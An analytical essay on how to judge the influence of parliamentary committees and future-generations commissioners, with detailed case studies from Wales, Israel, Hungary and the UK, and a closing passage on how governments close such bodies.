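John Turnpenny, Duncan Russel and Tim Rayner studied the Environmental Audit Committee by analysing 21 of its reports and conducting 19 interviews between July 2009 and September 2010, on a grant of £7,477. The University of East Anglia's *Reforming the Environmental Audit Committee* describes the four roles they found it played. The committee brokered knowledge between researchers and policymakers, acted as an entrepreneur by matching problems to possible solutions when the politics were favourable, and advocated ideas it found convincing. It was also a scrutineer that could shame ministers or, as a "critical friend", point out inconsistencies.

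They nevertheless concluded that the committee had limited influence on the government's environmental policy. *Reining in the executive* (Russel, Turnpenny and Rayner, 2013) explains this with delegation theory, which treats politics as a chain of people handing tasks to others. Voters hand power to MPs, MPs leave the running of the country to ministers, and ministers leave the detail to departments. At each link, the people doing the work know more than the people who gave it to them and may want different things. Whoever hands over a task therefore needs a way to find out what happened and to make those doing the work change course. A select committee finds out what happened on behalf of the Commons, after the event. The researchers argue that the UK's system of delegation is incomplete and that this leaves an "accountability deficit".

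The process probably fails after the committee has reached its findings. Only the Commons as a whole could press a minister to act on them, and the governing party's MPs rarely turn on a minister over a missed environmental target. If this is the main obstacle, better reports will have limited effect.

A later inquiry by the committee was a small test of the theory. The new government of 2010 was closing two other environmental advisory bodies, and the committee examined how to fill the gap. In their evidence, Turnpenny and Russel advised the committee to cover fewer subjects in more depth and to get more staff. The committee's 2011 report made 13 headline recommendations, two of which drew on the researchers' evidence. Ministers agreed with one, on involving a wider range of experts early, but offered no clear way of doing it. They rejected the other, which called for a new sustainable development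 strategy. The researchers had wanted that strategy to include possible sanctions for departments that performed badly, the sort of consequence that is missing according to delegation theory.

The committee adopted several of the researchers' ideas that needed nobody else's consent. It committed to appointing two specialist advisers, set up a network of academics and held more sessions in which experts debated one another. So the research seems to have had more effect on the committee than the committee had on the government. This account comes from a statement that the university wrote to demonstrate the impact of its research, which gave it a reason to overstate that impact. Its admission that ministers dismissed both recommendations is therefore more credible.

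The committee's own chairs have since offered limited evidence of its influence. Philip Dunne, who led it until 2024, told PoliticsHome that it had held 178 meetings since early 2020 and published 23 reports and more than 2,200 written submissions. These figures measure only activity, and Dunne left others to judge whether the committee had made a difference. His successor, Toby Perkins, discussed its "real time influence on legislation" on the Green Alliance podcast *Inside Westminster’s environmental watchdog with Toby Perkins MP* (2026). A bill's drafting history would be better evidence of that influence than a chair's account, although chairs know things that outsiders don't.

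In May 2026 the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, answered 14 follow-up questions from the committee, which she had appeared before in March, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2026). She promised to supply the terms of reference of the board that oversees delivery of the government's environmental improvement plan, and confirmed that nobody had completed a cost-benefit analysis of nationalising the water companies. She also explained why ministers had turned down proposed extensions of species protection. An uptake rate would record only that refusal. The committee had also obtained two answers that could help anyone who wanted to argue with her, but the letter gives no sign that it had changed her mind, much as the research of 2009–10 would lead one to expect.

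### Following one decision

The Liaison Committee's leading example of influence is the health committee's work on childhood obesity. In 2015 the health committee made nine main recommendations, including a tax on sugary drinks, and the government adopted the tax within a few months. On this account, the committee appears to have been very influential.

An evaluator would need to know who else was asking for the tax. Public Health England, a government agency, had already reviewed the evidence to inform the government's obesity strategy, and campaigners were active too. To credit the committee with the tax, the evaluator would also need the Treasury's papers, to see when officials first worked on the idea and whether the committee's report changed their plans. Without those papers, the timing suggests that the committee had influence but doesn't establish it.

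A less famous part of the story is better evidence of the committee's influence. Public Health England had decided to delay publishing its review, but eventually published it after the committee asked for it repeatedly and questioned the agency's chief executive at a hearing. Because the agency reversed its own decision under pressure from the committee, it is unusually clear what would have happened otherwise. The reversal gave the public and campaigners the evidence before ministers published their strategy. Reversals like this one are useful evidence of influence because they are easier to attribute than decisions that several groups wanted at once.

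The committee returned to obesity in 2017 and 2018. The Liaison Committee calls the 2017 inquiry "instrumental" in getting the government to publish a second part of its strategy, and reports that ministers have carried out many of the ten recommendations made in 2018. The Liaison Committee is made up of committee chairs, who are here assessing the work of one of their own, so its claims deserve some skepticism. They are still a good argument for returning to a subject, which committees often fail to do because they move on to the next inquiry.

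A single case is easy to cherry-pick. *The Role of Select Committees*, a book chapter on how committees in both Houses affect legislation, covers 12 bills, which is much better than one. It describes extensive influence on the policy agenda, members' knowledge, debates and amendments, even though select committees have only a small formal part in making law. The result still depends on which bills a researcher picks. The Commons justice committee, for instance, influenced penal policy several times between 2010 and 2015, mostly through niche inquiries or ones that it started early, but had less effect on the government's flagship reforms. A researcher would therefore judge the committee more powerful after tracing only the niche decisions than after tracing only the flagship reforms.

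### Counting mentions in Parliament

Researchers associated with the London School of Economics (LSE), Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan, collected every mention of the Climate Change Committee in Parliament between December 2008 and April 2018, roughly its first ten years. Members of the Commons cited it 484 times and members of the Lords 372 times, according to LSE. It came up in debates on 21 government bills. Members of the Commons mentioned it almost five times as often as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the science.

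The researchers also examined how speakers used the committee's work. All the major parties used it, mostly to hold ministers to account or to argue for stronger policy, on energy and flood defences as well as carbon budgets. The researchers found little evidence that ministers cited the committee to justify what they had already decided, as the cynical theory would predict. They saw the committee mainly as a trusted source of information, and occasionally as a promoter of its own ideas.

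This is probably the best evidence against the cynical theory for any of the bodies discussed so far, but it has limits. Fankhauser disclosed that he was a member of the Climate Change Committee from 2008 to 2016, which is most of the period studied. Two assistants did the initial coding, and a lead researcher separately coded a sample to check reliability. More importantly, an MP can quote the committee at length and still lose the vote. In 2016 Parliament ignored the committee's advice to include international shipping in the carbon budgets.

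A rise in parliamentary mentions can also reflect growing opposition to an advisory body, because politicians mention a body when they attack it as well as when they cite its advice. Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, extend Averchenkova's earlier work to cover 2019 to 2025. They draw on more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions and examine the effects of Brexit, the pandemic, the cost of living and growing polarisation over climate policy. If they counted in the same way as the first study, that is about 240 contributions a year, against roughly 90 before, but the total alone wouldn't show how many were hostile.

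Applying this measure to a small body takes little work. A researcher could read every mention of the Animal Sentience Committee in Hansard in a few days and note whether the speaker was questioning a minister, moving an amendment, defending a policy or criticising the committee. This would pick up the two amendments to the planning bill, which cite the committee's letter, but would miss an MP who borrowed the argument without naming its source.

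### Comparing countries

More than 40 countries now have a climate advisory body, which should make comparison possible. Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni (2021) reviewed the research for ScienceBrief in *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*. They were optimistic about such bodies but wanted more evidence of their effectiveness. They thought bodies insulated from short-term electoral politics were more likely to influence policy.

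Denmark makes its climate commitments credible through agreements between political parties, whereas the UK relies on legal targets and an independent monitor. An expert council therefore has less to do in Denmark, and researchers thought that the Danish one had had little influence. A drafter looking for a foreign model to copy might compare Denmark's weak council with Britain's strong committee and wrongly attribute the difference to the wording of the Danish law rather than to how Danish parties make deals.

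Global Challenges Foundation's *Climate Policy Councils Success Factors and Lessons Learned 2021* (2021) says that such councils need enough money, a secretariat and established routines for dealing with government. This is plausible and agrees with what select committee staff say about relationships. But such lessons come mostly from experience, and nobody has measured how much influence an extra official or a fixed annual meeting adds.

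The evidence on climate councils has the same main problem as the evidence on fiscal councils, because a government already keen to act is more likely to set up a strong council. Climate councils have an advantage over most reporting bodies in that every country estimates its emissions in roughly comparable ways. But emissions also fall for reasons unrelated to a council, such as a recession or gas becoming cheaper than coal. Researchers comparing bodies for animals or future generations would first have to agree on what to measure, and an evaluator of the Welsh commissioner has even less to compare.

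### Designs that are missing

None of the researchers above assigned reviews at random, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a review changes policy. An advisory body that can't review every policy could do this fairly easily by listing policies that are equally worth reviewing, reviewing a randomly chosen half, and comparing how much the policies in each half changed between first draft and final version.

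The committee reviews too few policies each year for a lottery to detect even a large effect quickly. Suppose that departments strengthen the protection for animals in 20% of the policies that nobody reviews and in 40% of those that the committee reviews. An evaluator would need about 80 policies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At three or four reports a year, the Animal Sentience Committee would need at least 20 years to review that many. A lottery would also miss the effect of anticipation, because officials working on the unreviewed policies would know that the committee might have picked theirs. Shorter reviews of more policies would help with the first problem. To study the second, the committee could tell some departments that it will examine half their policies this year and others that it will examine none, then compare the unreviewed policies in the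 two sets of departments.

Comparisons over time would be less rigorous but easier. Because the animals Act does not cover devolved policy, a researcher could compare how UK and Scottish government documents discussed animals before and after 2023. The Act might not be the cause of any difference found, since Scotland has its own animal welfare advisers and the two governments vary in other ways, but the comparison would still be more informative than another count of replies.

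Few evaluations measure whether the advice helped those it was meant to protect. Ministers may accept and carry out a recommendation without improving hens' lives, because farmers ignore the new rule or because the recommendation was a poor idea. Checking this requires data on injuries, inspections or prosecutions from several years later, and the Animal Sentience Committee's enforcement report shows that those data are patchy.

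Any advisory body could afford to run a forecasting exercise. Before publishing a report, it could ask five people who know the department well how likely ministers would be to carry out each recommendation within two years if the report never appeared. The forecasters would have to keep the recommendations confidential. If they expected ministers to carry out 30 of 100 recommendations anyway, and ministers carried out 40, the best guess would be that the report led to 10 more being carried out. The forecasters could easily be wrong by 10 on a single report, so the body would need to repeat the exercise and publish the misses as well.

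## Judging a decade of work: the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Wales is the best place to attempt a full evaluation of a reporting body because so many partial evaluations already exist. The country has had two commissioners, Sophie Howe from 2016 and Derek Walker from 2023. Each published a large report the year before a Senedd election, and the Auditor General also published a report both times. Between May and December 2025, a Senedd committee took evidence on the Act's first ten years.

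Most of this evidence concerns the Act rather than the commissioner. When Walker appeared before the committee, its chair, Jenny Rathbone, told him that he was "not here today to be scrutinised" (Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, 2025). An evaluator has to judge the two separately, because public bodies could ignore the Act however good the commissioner was, or could improve for reasons unrelated to the office.

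### How the office spends its time

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales mainly gives advice. The office recorded doing so 492 times in 2025–26, or about twice every working day. Attendees rated its training 6 out of 7, and its 34 events reached more than 2,000 people. These figures, which the office collected itself, show that it was busy and that public servants liked the training, but not that anyone made a different decision afterwards.

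Much of the advice resembles coaching. In his first two years Walker met twice with the leaders of all 56 public bodies covered by the Act. He looks at how each body has scored itself on the Act's ways of working, then asks its leaders why they haven't done certain things. One council wanted accreditation as a Real Living Wage employer, meaning one that pays a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, so he introduced it to the organisation that could help. He told the committee that he applies some of this pressure in private because it can work better than publicity. That may be true, but private pressure leaves evaluators little evidence to examine.

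The office has much more trouble monitoring what public bodies achieve. Together they have set nearly 300 objectives and 2,200 steps towards them, with different targets and dates, and some bodies don't explain how they will deliver them. Walker said that his office had lost five staff a couple of years earlier and that monitoring could take up all its resources. He wants the law to require bodies to state a deadline, a budget and a measure of success for each objective, and to send him their plans and annual reports. Anyone drafting a similar law should include these requirements from the start, since a commissioner can't compare 56 bodies that each report in their own way.

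### Fifty recommendations and the replies

Walker's 2025 report made 50 recommendations to the Welsh Government and other public bodies. Fifty of the 56 bodies replied, a good response given that none had a legal duty to. According to the commissioner's briefing for new ministers, the bodies have adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%. These are presumably shares of all the answers, since many bodies answered the same recommendations. Together they make 52%, which matches the "more than half" in Walker's annual summary.

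The Welsh Government's own answers were less favourable. Walker received them in November 2025, and Hutt (2026) published them on 24 March, shortly before the Senedd election. The Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026) covers the 46 recommendations that applied to ministers.

| Label the government used | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 | 13% | A deforestation-free public sector by 2028: buyers already use a tool that warns of the risk |
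| Accept | 12 | 26% | A "futures champion" in each body: an existing team will take on the role |
| Accept in principle | 12 | 26% | First Minister to be responsible for the Act: another minister keeps the job until the election |
| Considering for the future | 12 | 26% | A law making culture a statutory requirement: a matter for the next Senedd |
| Not applicable | 3 | 7% | A commission on AI in public services: ministers already have an advisory group |
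| Reject | 1 | 2% | Ring-fenced money for preventing problems such as ill health |

Ministers adopted or accepted 39% of the recommendations, compared with 52% for public bodies as a whole. Ministers had to respond to some of the most expensive recommendations, such as free school meals for every child up to 16, so their lower rate is unsurprising. But their rate matters more than the average because the other bodies depend on ministers for money and legislation.

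The 39% figure also overstates the effect of Walker's recommendations. All six explanations for "adopted" rely mainly on things the government was already doing or had already announced. Walker asked for a plan for green skills by 2027, and ministers cited one from 2023. He asked them to make Wales a "Marmot nation", which would apply the epidemiologist Michael Marmot's principles for reducing health inequality. The health secretary had announced that about five weeks before Walker's report came out. Walker may have influenced the announcement in some other way, but his recommendation can't have caused it.

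"Accept in principle" also needs careful interpretation. According to Walker's briefing, it means that bodies are "actively working" on a recommendation, but the answer about the First Minister's responsibility left things as they were. All three "not applicable" answers explain why ministers prefer a different approach. Under the coding rule applied earlier to the Animal Sentience Committee's enforcement report, they would count as rejections, bringing the total to four.

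The Senedd committee specifically supported five of Walker's recommendations: reviewing the Act, simplifying local partnerships, ring-fencing money for prevention, setting multi-year budgets and mapping what public bodies spend on prevention. The government deferred the review, rejected the ring-fence and accepted the other three only in principle.

#### Changes since the report

Walker also reports a 38% increase since April 2025 in the number of public bodies with Real Living Wage accreditation. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* gave the starting figure as 13 of the 56, so the number has probably risen to 18. This is real progress for their staff, but about two-thirds of the bodies still lack accreditation.

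Other claims differ between documents. Walker's annual summary says the office "encouraged 15 councils to develop" plans for a secure local food supply, whereas his briefing says that 15 councils accept they need such a plan and that the office is helping three of them. Both statements can be true, but the second is more useful to an evaluator. Similarly, 32 bodies have committed to mapping their spending on prevention, and the office has been doing the mapping with five.

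The strongest result concerns public services boards, which bring together the council, health board, fire service and environment agency in each area. All 13 are now assessing the risks that climate change poses to their communities, compared with about half before the report. The office had asked for these assessments and helped with them, and Walker was due in Powys for that purpose the day after his hearing. Some boards might have started anyway, and an assessment doesn't protect anyone from a flood, but the change is specific, and an outsider could trace it by asking the boards when and why they began.

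### What 86% approval means

Walker says in his summary that 86% of stakeholders had a positive impression of him and his team. The figure comes from an online survey that the consultancy Cavendish ran for his office between 29 September and 17 October 2025. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The Well-being of Future Generations Act and the Commissioner* (2025) includes the results, along with several other figures that seem to conflict.

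| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 86% | Respondents who rated their impression of the commissioner and his team at 3 or more out of 5 |
| Over 75% | Respondents who rated their awareness of the commissioner and his team at 3 or more out of 5 |
| 56% | Respondents who thought the office promoted long-term thinking "well" or "very well" |
| About 60% | Written comments that were positive about the Act |
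| 38% | Local authority respondents who were positive about the Act |

The executive summary gives "over 75%" as the share with a favourable impression, but the main text uses that figure for awareness and 86% for favourability, so the summary probably uses the wrong figure. The larger problem is that the 86% includes everyone who chose 3, the middle of the scale, so someone with no strong opinion would count as having a favourable impression. The 56% excludes lukewarm answers, so it better indicates how many people think the office does its job well, at least in promoting long-term thinking. Fewer than 18% thought it did any of its main activities badly.

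The sample is also weak. Only 213 people replied, and because invitations went out by email, through the office's networks and on social media, people who already knew the office were more likely to take part. Almost half worked for or represented local authorities. Cavendish suggested that the councils' view was cooler because some officers were nervous about naming their employers, which left elected councillors, who may be more sceptical, over-represented. This explanation is mostly a guess, because 72 of the 104 local authority respondents gave no role and only seven said they were councillors.

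Nobody can survey the future generations the office exists to protect. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a letter from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks today's decision-makers for clean air and good lives, but real children in 2050 may not feel the same way. Surveying the officials whom the commissioner advises and criticises is a poor substitute, because they could give high ratings to a commissioner who was too gentle with them.

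### What the auditor, the Senedd and the public found

The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, published *No time to lose* in April 2025. In the passages the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee quotes, he found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing plans and daily decisions. But he found public bodies that had given it little or no explicit thought, and concluded that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He thought the health service had the most left to do.

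His verdict deserves more weight than the office's figures, because his staff examine public bodies directly and have no stake in the commissioner's success. But the Act largely confines his examinations to how bodies set their objectives, so he sees less of what happens afterwards. He has asked for a broader and simpler duty, and the committee agreed.

The committee reached much the same conclusion in March 2026. It found good practice in places, but thought that change across the whole system was "proving to be elusive". Its six members came from four parties, and three, including the chair, belonged to the governing Labour Party, which makes the criticism more credible. The committee had received 59 written submissions and heard from nearly 350 citizens.

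Few of those citizens knew about the Act. They liked its aims once somebody explained them, but many described public consultations as tokenistic. One said the council listened only about minor things, "like picking benches for a park". Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University told the committee that the Act had led public bodies to make only simple changes to how they involve people, or none at all. This lack of progress is particularly damaging because involving the public is one of the Act's five required ways of working, and it costs less than building hospitals.

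Low public awareness might not matter if officials applied the Act well without prompting. Voluntary groups told the committee that people need to see public bodies treating them differently more than they need to know the Act in detail. But Walker argued that he is more likely to get public bodies to act if citizens also hold them to account. An advisory office has few other ways to apply pressure, so low awareness is a bigger problem for him than it would be for a regulator.

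#### Prevention and the missing baseline

The committee regarded the failure to prevent problems as the most urgent failing. Public bodies tend to cut preventive work when money is short, because people notice a closed hospital ward sooner than a cancelled exercise programme. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, told the committee that many pilots on preventing diabetes had been conclusive, including a recent one by Public Health Wales, a national agency. She said they get a couple of years of trial funding, and then there is no money to extend them.

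She also said that, apart from the Welsh Government in 2017, no public body could tell the office how much it spent on prevention. The office heard that bodies were cutting this spending but could not check. Its current mapping work should eventually provide a baseline, about ten years after the duties began. A new reporting body should collect its baseline before the law takes effect, when this takes little work and the figures can't yet embarrass anyone.

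National statistics can't show what difference the commissioner has made. Wales tracks 50 indicators of well-being, and by 2025 some environmental measures had improved and certain pay gaps had narrowed, while healthy life expectancy had fallen and poverty persisted. It would be unfair to credit the commissioner with the improvements or blame him for the other results, because the pandemic, Brexit and the rising cost of living all came in the same decade, and the UK government controls most taxes and benefits.

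#### Value for money

Walker told ministers in his briefing that the committee had said he and his team offer "good value for money". The committee only noted that stakeholders had said so, and it found value for money difficult to assess. Many of those stakeholders receive the office's help for free, so they were likely to consider it good value.

The Auditor General had not assessed the Act's value for money and thought this might be impossible. That seems too pessimistic about the office itself, which would cover its cost if its advice saved the Welsh public sector about one pound in every 19,000. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, suggested that auditors or another Senedd committee examine where the office's money goes and what it produces. They could begin by asking the recipients of a sample of the 492 pieces of advice what they did next.

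The larger burden falls on the bodies that have to comply. The Vale of Glamorgan Council said its public services board spends nearly half of every five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan. Nobody appears to have added up this time across Wales. The Welsh Government brought in a researcher to design an evaluation, but left the decision on whether to carry it out until after the 2026 election. Walker said he was asked for an interview only in the researcher's last week.

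### The motorway Wales did not build

Supporters of the Act often credit it and Howe with the Welsh Government's decision in June 2019 not to build a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. The road would have cost more than £1 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with protected wildlife. Howe argued against the road in public and in evidence to the planning inquiry.

The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, said he refused because the road would cost too much and would damage the Levels. He gave the damage great weight, and said he would have refused because of it even if the money had been available. The environmental reason is close to Howe's case. But conservation groups had opposed a motorway across the Levels long before Wales had a commissioner, and the planning inspector had heard her objections and still recommended building the road.

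The change of First Minister is probably the most important of the other causes. Drakeford had replaced Carwyn Jones six months before the decision. Jones's government had promoted the road while the Act was in force and Howe was in office, so the Act and Howe were not enough to stop it. The political mood was also changing, and ministers had declared a climate emergency five weeks before the decision.

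Howe may have made refusal easier by giving Drakeford a respectable argument, based on Welsh law, for overruling an inspector. That would be valuable, but much less than stopping the road. To show that she did more, an evaluator would need to see the advice officials gave both First Ministers and whether her evidence changed it. Howe was among the witnesses who told the Senedd committee how hard it is to show that the Act caused a particular decision.

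The argument over the M4 has also resumed. In October 2026 the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales issued a warning headed "Don't take Wales backwards" before a new announcement on the motorway. Even after winning an argument with one government, a commissioner may have to make the same case to the next.

### What the formal reviews changed

One of Howe's two section 20 reviews examined how public bodies buy goods and services, and the other examined how the Welsh Government was applying the Act. Walker told the committee that the bodies concerned accepted the recommendations. The Institute of Welsh Affairs thought it unclear whether the reviews had led to any change.

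The best evidence that they did comes from Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible. In a written answer to the Senedd (2026), she called the commissioner's work "a leading contributory factor" in a 2023 law on socially responsible procurement. This is stronger evidence than the commissioner's own claim would be, because Hutt was sharing credit for the law. But she had reason to praise the reviews, since she had recently told the committee that the commissioner needed no stronger enforcement powers. The law also covers how government works with employers and trade unions, and some of its supporters cared more about that.

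Hutt also said that the review of the Welsh Government led directly to its Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan, a list of internal changes. When Walker said the review showed that ministers could do more and provide more leadership, Rathbone replied that it sounded "a bit woolly". Walker answered that the plan contains specific actions and that his staff meet officials every three to six months to follow them up. Brousseau-Navarro added that new laws and policies now take more account of the Act, and that the government's team for this work has grown.

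The government's replies to the 2025 report partly support them. Officials intend to put four of Walker's recommendations into the next version of the plan, so the review seems to have created a lasting way for later advice to reach the civil service. They also intend to carry over "any uncompleted actions from the original", which means some actions were still unfinished three years after the review.

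The threat of a review may also have had an effect that no reply would record. Howe told the committee that it had sometimes been enough to make a body act. This is the "generating fear" that researchers found around select committees, but here the evidence comes from the person who made the threats. Walker would like to do a review every six months if he had the resources. He was preparing to announce his first in November 2025, and the threat will be more credible if bodies see him carry it out.

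### Encouragement or enforcement

The committee heard repeatedly that the Act "lacks teeth". Environmental groups and charities made this complaint, and so did the Welsh Local Government Association, whose member councils would be among the first to face stronger enforcement. The association pointed out that the Act gives nobody a clear way to test whether a decision advances the well-being goals, and sets no consequences for decisions that don't.

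On the other side, the Welsh NHS Confederation, Public Health Wales and others feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with mere compliance. These bodies have an obvious interest in not being sued, but several people without that interest also favoured persuasion, including Howe, the Auditor General and Jane Davidson, the former minister who had championed the Act.

Brousseau-Navarro, a lawyer, described three kinds of Welsh commissioner. A promoter advises and encourages, as the Future Generations Commissioner does. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, defends the rights of a particular group and can take up individual cases. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, checks whether bodies meet legal standards and can impose consequences, with a tribunal to hear appeals. She compared applying the Act to learning to swim, because most people need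 help and can't learn from a manual. She worried that sanctions would use up the money that now pays for that help.

The fear of box-ticking is reasonable, but Wales already has plenty of it without enforcement. One local authority respondent to the Cavendish survey described "poor quality boilerplate assessments" that cost money and contribute nothing to policy. A respondent from another public body said people recite the Act at the start of meetings and rarely mention it again. Legal action could make this worse, because a judge can more easily check whether a council filled in a form than whether it thought seriously about the long term.

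Whether the threat of a court case would help depends on why public bodies fall short. It should help if they understand the Act and choose to ignore it. But if a health board wants to prevent diabetes and has to spend its budget on people who are already ill, a lawsuit will only add to its costs. The evidence points to both problems. Bodies can't easily blame a lack of money for tokenistic consultations, but their failure to invest in prevention owes a lot to short budgets, which ministers could change without giving the commissioner any new powers.

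The committee rejected a full regulator in favour of what it called an evolutionary approach. It proposed letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against any decision contrary to the Act's principles and goals. Rathbone said in the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) that she wanted the Act to have "real teeth". The proposal would be hard to apply as it stands, because a judge would have to choose between conflicting goals, which is normally a politician's job. The Act's seven goals include both a prosperous Wales and a resilient one, and a road like the M4 scheme could plausibly serve the first while damaging the second.

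Walker suggested getting around this by adding a few standards that a body has either met or not, which citizens could also use. Howe's narrower proposal would let commissioners formally follow up their section 20 reviews and apply to a court if a body failed to comply with a review's requirements. Howe's proposal seems the best place to start, because the court would be examining a specific duty, such as the duty to publish reasons for refusing a recommendation, and everyday advice could stay as friendly as it is now. But it would achieve little if the office still carried out a review only once every few years.

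### A new government's turn to answer

After Plaid Cymru took office under Rhun ap Iorwerth in May 2026, Walker requested an update to the March replies to his 50 recommendations by 1 November, a deadline he set himself. Also in May, he wrote in *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026) that the "true measure" of the new government would be whether it chose short-term fixes or long-term action.

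Plaid Cymru had already addressed two of the recommendations in outline in its manifesto. It promised to carry out the review of the Act that the previous government had put off, and to draw a new map for regional cooperation between councils, which could simplify the partnerships Walker complained about. Walker can't claim much credit for either promise, because the Auditor General had also called for an evaluation of the Act and councils had complained about the partnerships for years.

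The twelve recommendations that Labour ministers deferred are a better test. They include a culture law, wider free school meals and fair-work conditions for businesses that receive public money. In several cases the old government said its successor would have to decide. The new ministers can't use that excuse, so an evaluator should compare their answers with the old ones and check especially which recommendations now have a date or a budget.

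## Surviving a change of government

Wales's new ministers have so far kept the commissioner they inherited. Incoming governments in Israel, Hungary and the UK treated similar bodies worse. A government can get rid of such a body, or remove most of its usefulness, in several ways, some of which require no action.

| What happens | What the government has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Pass a law | The Conservative plan to scrap the UK's Climate Change Act |
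| Merger into a larger office | Usually pass a law | Hungary's commissioner, 2012 |
| Unfilled post | Nothing | Israel's commissioner, from 2006 |
| Budget cut | Spend less | The UK's Sustainable Development Commission, which lost all its money in 2011 |
| Narrower remit | Pass a law or rewrite the terms of reference | The plan for New Zealand's Climate Change Commission |
| Being ignored | Nothing | Recommendations that ministers "note" |

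Only one of the three closures below required a new law. Repeal attracts the most attention because its opponents know about it in advance and can vote against it.

### Israel: the post nobody filled

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. Yosef Lapid, who led the secular Shinui party, had wanted a separate body that ministers would have to consult before issuing regulations. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024) reports that the governing coalition accepted only a reduced version inside parliament, with defence and foreign affairs excluded from its remit. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge and former legal adviser to a Knesset committee, became the commissioner.

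Shoham received every bill. If he decided that one mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. A summary of it went to the full Knesset with the bill. He could also demand documents from any organisation the state auditor inspects, although a minister could withhold them on grounds such as national security. These rules come from a translation of the law in a paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016).

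Nothing in the translated law lets the commissioner block a bill, so Jones and colleagues overstate his powers when they describe them as an effective veto. He could delay a bill by asking for time, which matters most when a government is in a hurry. The commission's paper also says the commission could initiate bills, but the law lists only opinions, advice and recommendations.

Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the same year the Knesset got a new Speaker. The law required the Speaker to appoint a successor at least 30 days before a term ended, but only "if at all possible", and the Speaker appointed nobody. Shoham's former deputy, Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, told Kopča that this broke the law and that a petition to the Supreme Court did not lead to an appointment.

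By 30 October 2006, Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, was asking for an early debate on a bill to abolish the commissioner's post. His request is on the agenda in the minutes of the Knesset's House Committee, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006), which already list Shoham as the former commissioner. Kopča dates the abolition to 2007, but the post was still in the law in November 2010, when the same committee debated another bill to remove it. Yariv Levin, the committee's chair and one of the bill's two sponsors, said there was a commissioner in law but not in practice.

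In that debate, recorded in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), members were unusually frank about why they wanted to abolish the post. Moshe Gafni, the other sponsor, complained that members already had to worry about legal advisers, the state's auditor and the Supreme Court, and did not need another supervisor. He added that the Knesset's research centre had grown a great deal since 2001. Rachel Adatto, speaking for the Kadima party, thought members had become so much more interested in the environment that nobody needed to make them think ahead.

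More fundamentally, Levin wanted forecasts but objected to an unelected official recommending what to do about them. He said he could argue with another member as an equal, but not with the oracle of Delphi. Another member, Dov Khenin, replied that the research centre was only supposed to provide information, whereas the commissioner presented the long-term view, which members were free to reject.

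The official reason for the closure was cost. Rachlevsky called this an excuse, and thought politicians had resented Shoham's media coverage and some businesses had felt threatened. Shoham told the committee that the attempts to close the office began after the change of government, and followed cases where the office had supported a long-term measure that hurt people with particular interests. Levin replied that this was the problem, because Shoham assumed that he saw the common good and that his opponents had only interests.

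The commission's strong powers contributed to its closure, but Levin did not change his position when Shoham offered to give up the right to delay bills and even the title of commissioner. He objected to an official with public standing giving an opinion, which any reporting body has to do. Weak support then made the closure easy. Environmental groups and the national students' union had organised a campaign by 2010, but by then the post had been empty for four years. Knesset members have since tried repeatedly to revive the commission, for example with the *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021), a bill from five members to set up a new one. By 2024, according to Rachlevsky, none of these bills had won enough votes.

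### Hungary: four commissioners become one

Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations grew out of a campaign by an environmental group, Védegylet, with strong support from the country's president. Parliament created the post in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, in May 2008. By December he had a staff of about 40, according to CONVERGE, a European research project. The office was large for this kind of work and handled more than 200 substantive cases a year.

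It also had the strongest legal protection of the three. Hungary's constitution guaranteed a right to a healthy environment, which the commissioner existed to defend, and electing a commissioner to the six-year term required two-thirds of parliament. But in April 2010 the right-wing party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution.

Until its new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, Hungary had four parliamentary commissioners, for civil rights, minorities, privacy and future generations, as the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *The State Audit Office* explains. The government replaced them with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with deputies for future generations and for minorities. Fülöp became a deputy and could use his powers only with the Commissioner's approval. He resigned the same year, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*,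 an account by the merged office, AJBH.

Jones and colleagues think Fülöp's interventions against government and business had probably created pressure to weaken him. That is plausible, since he could call for a halt to a damaging project. But the same reform also affected the other commissioners, so Fidesz may not have been targeting future generations in particular. The new constitution protects water, farmland and forests on their behalf.

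When Hungary moved the privacy commissioner's office to a new authority, the commissioner lost his job before his term ended. EU law required the office to be independent, so the European Commission took Hungary to court and won in 2014. No EU law gave a commissioner for future generations the same protection.

The deputy's post still exists, and filling it takes a two-thirds vote of parliament. One later candidate, Gyula Bándi, won by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. The post had so little power by then that politicians could easily agree on who should hold it.

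### The UK: closure without a vote

Tony Blair's Labour government set up the Sustainable Development Commission in 2000 as an adviser and later asked it to act as a watchdog too. The commission assessed departments' plans for sustainable development and often disagreed with government policy in its responses to consultations. It could not delay a bill, investigate a complaint or force a minister to reply.

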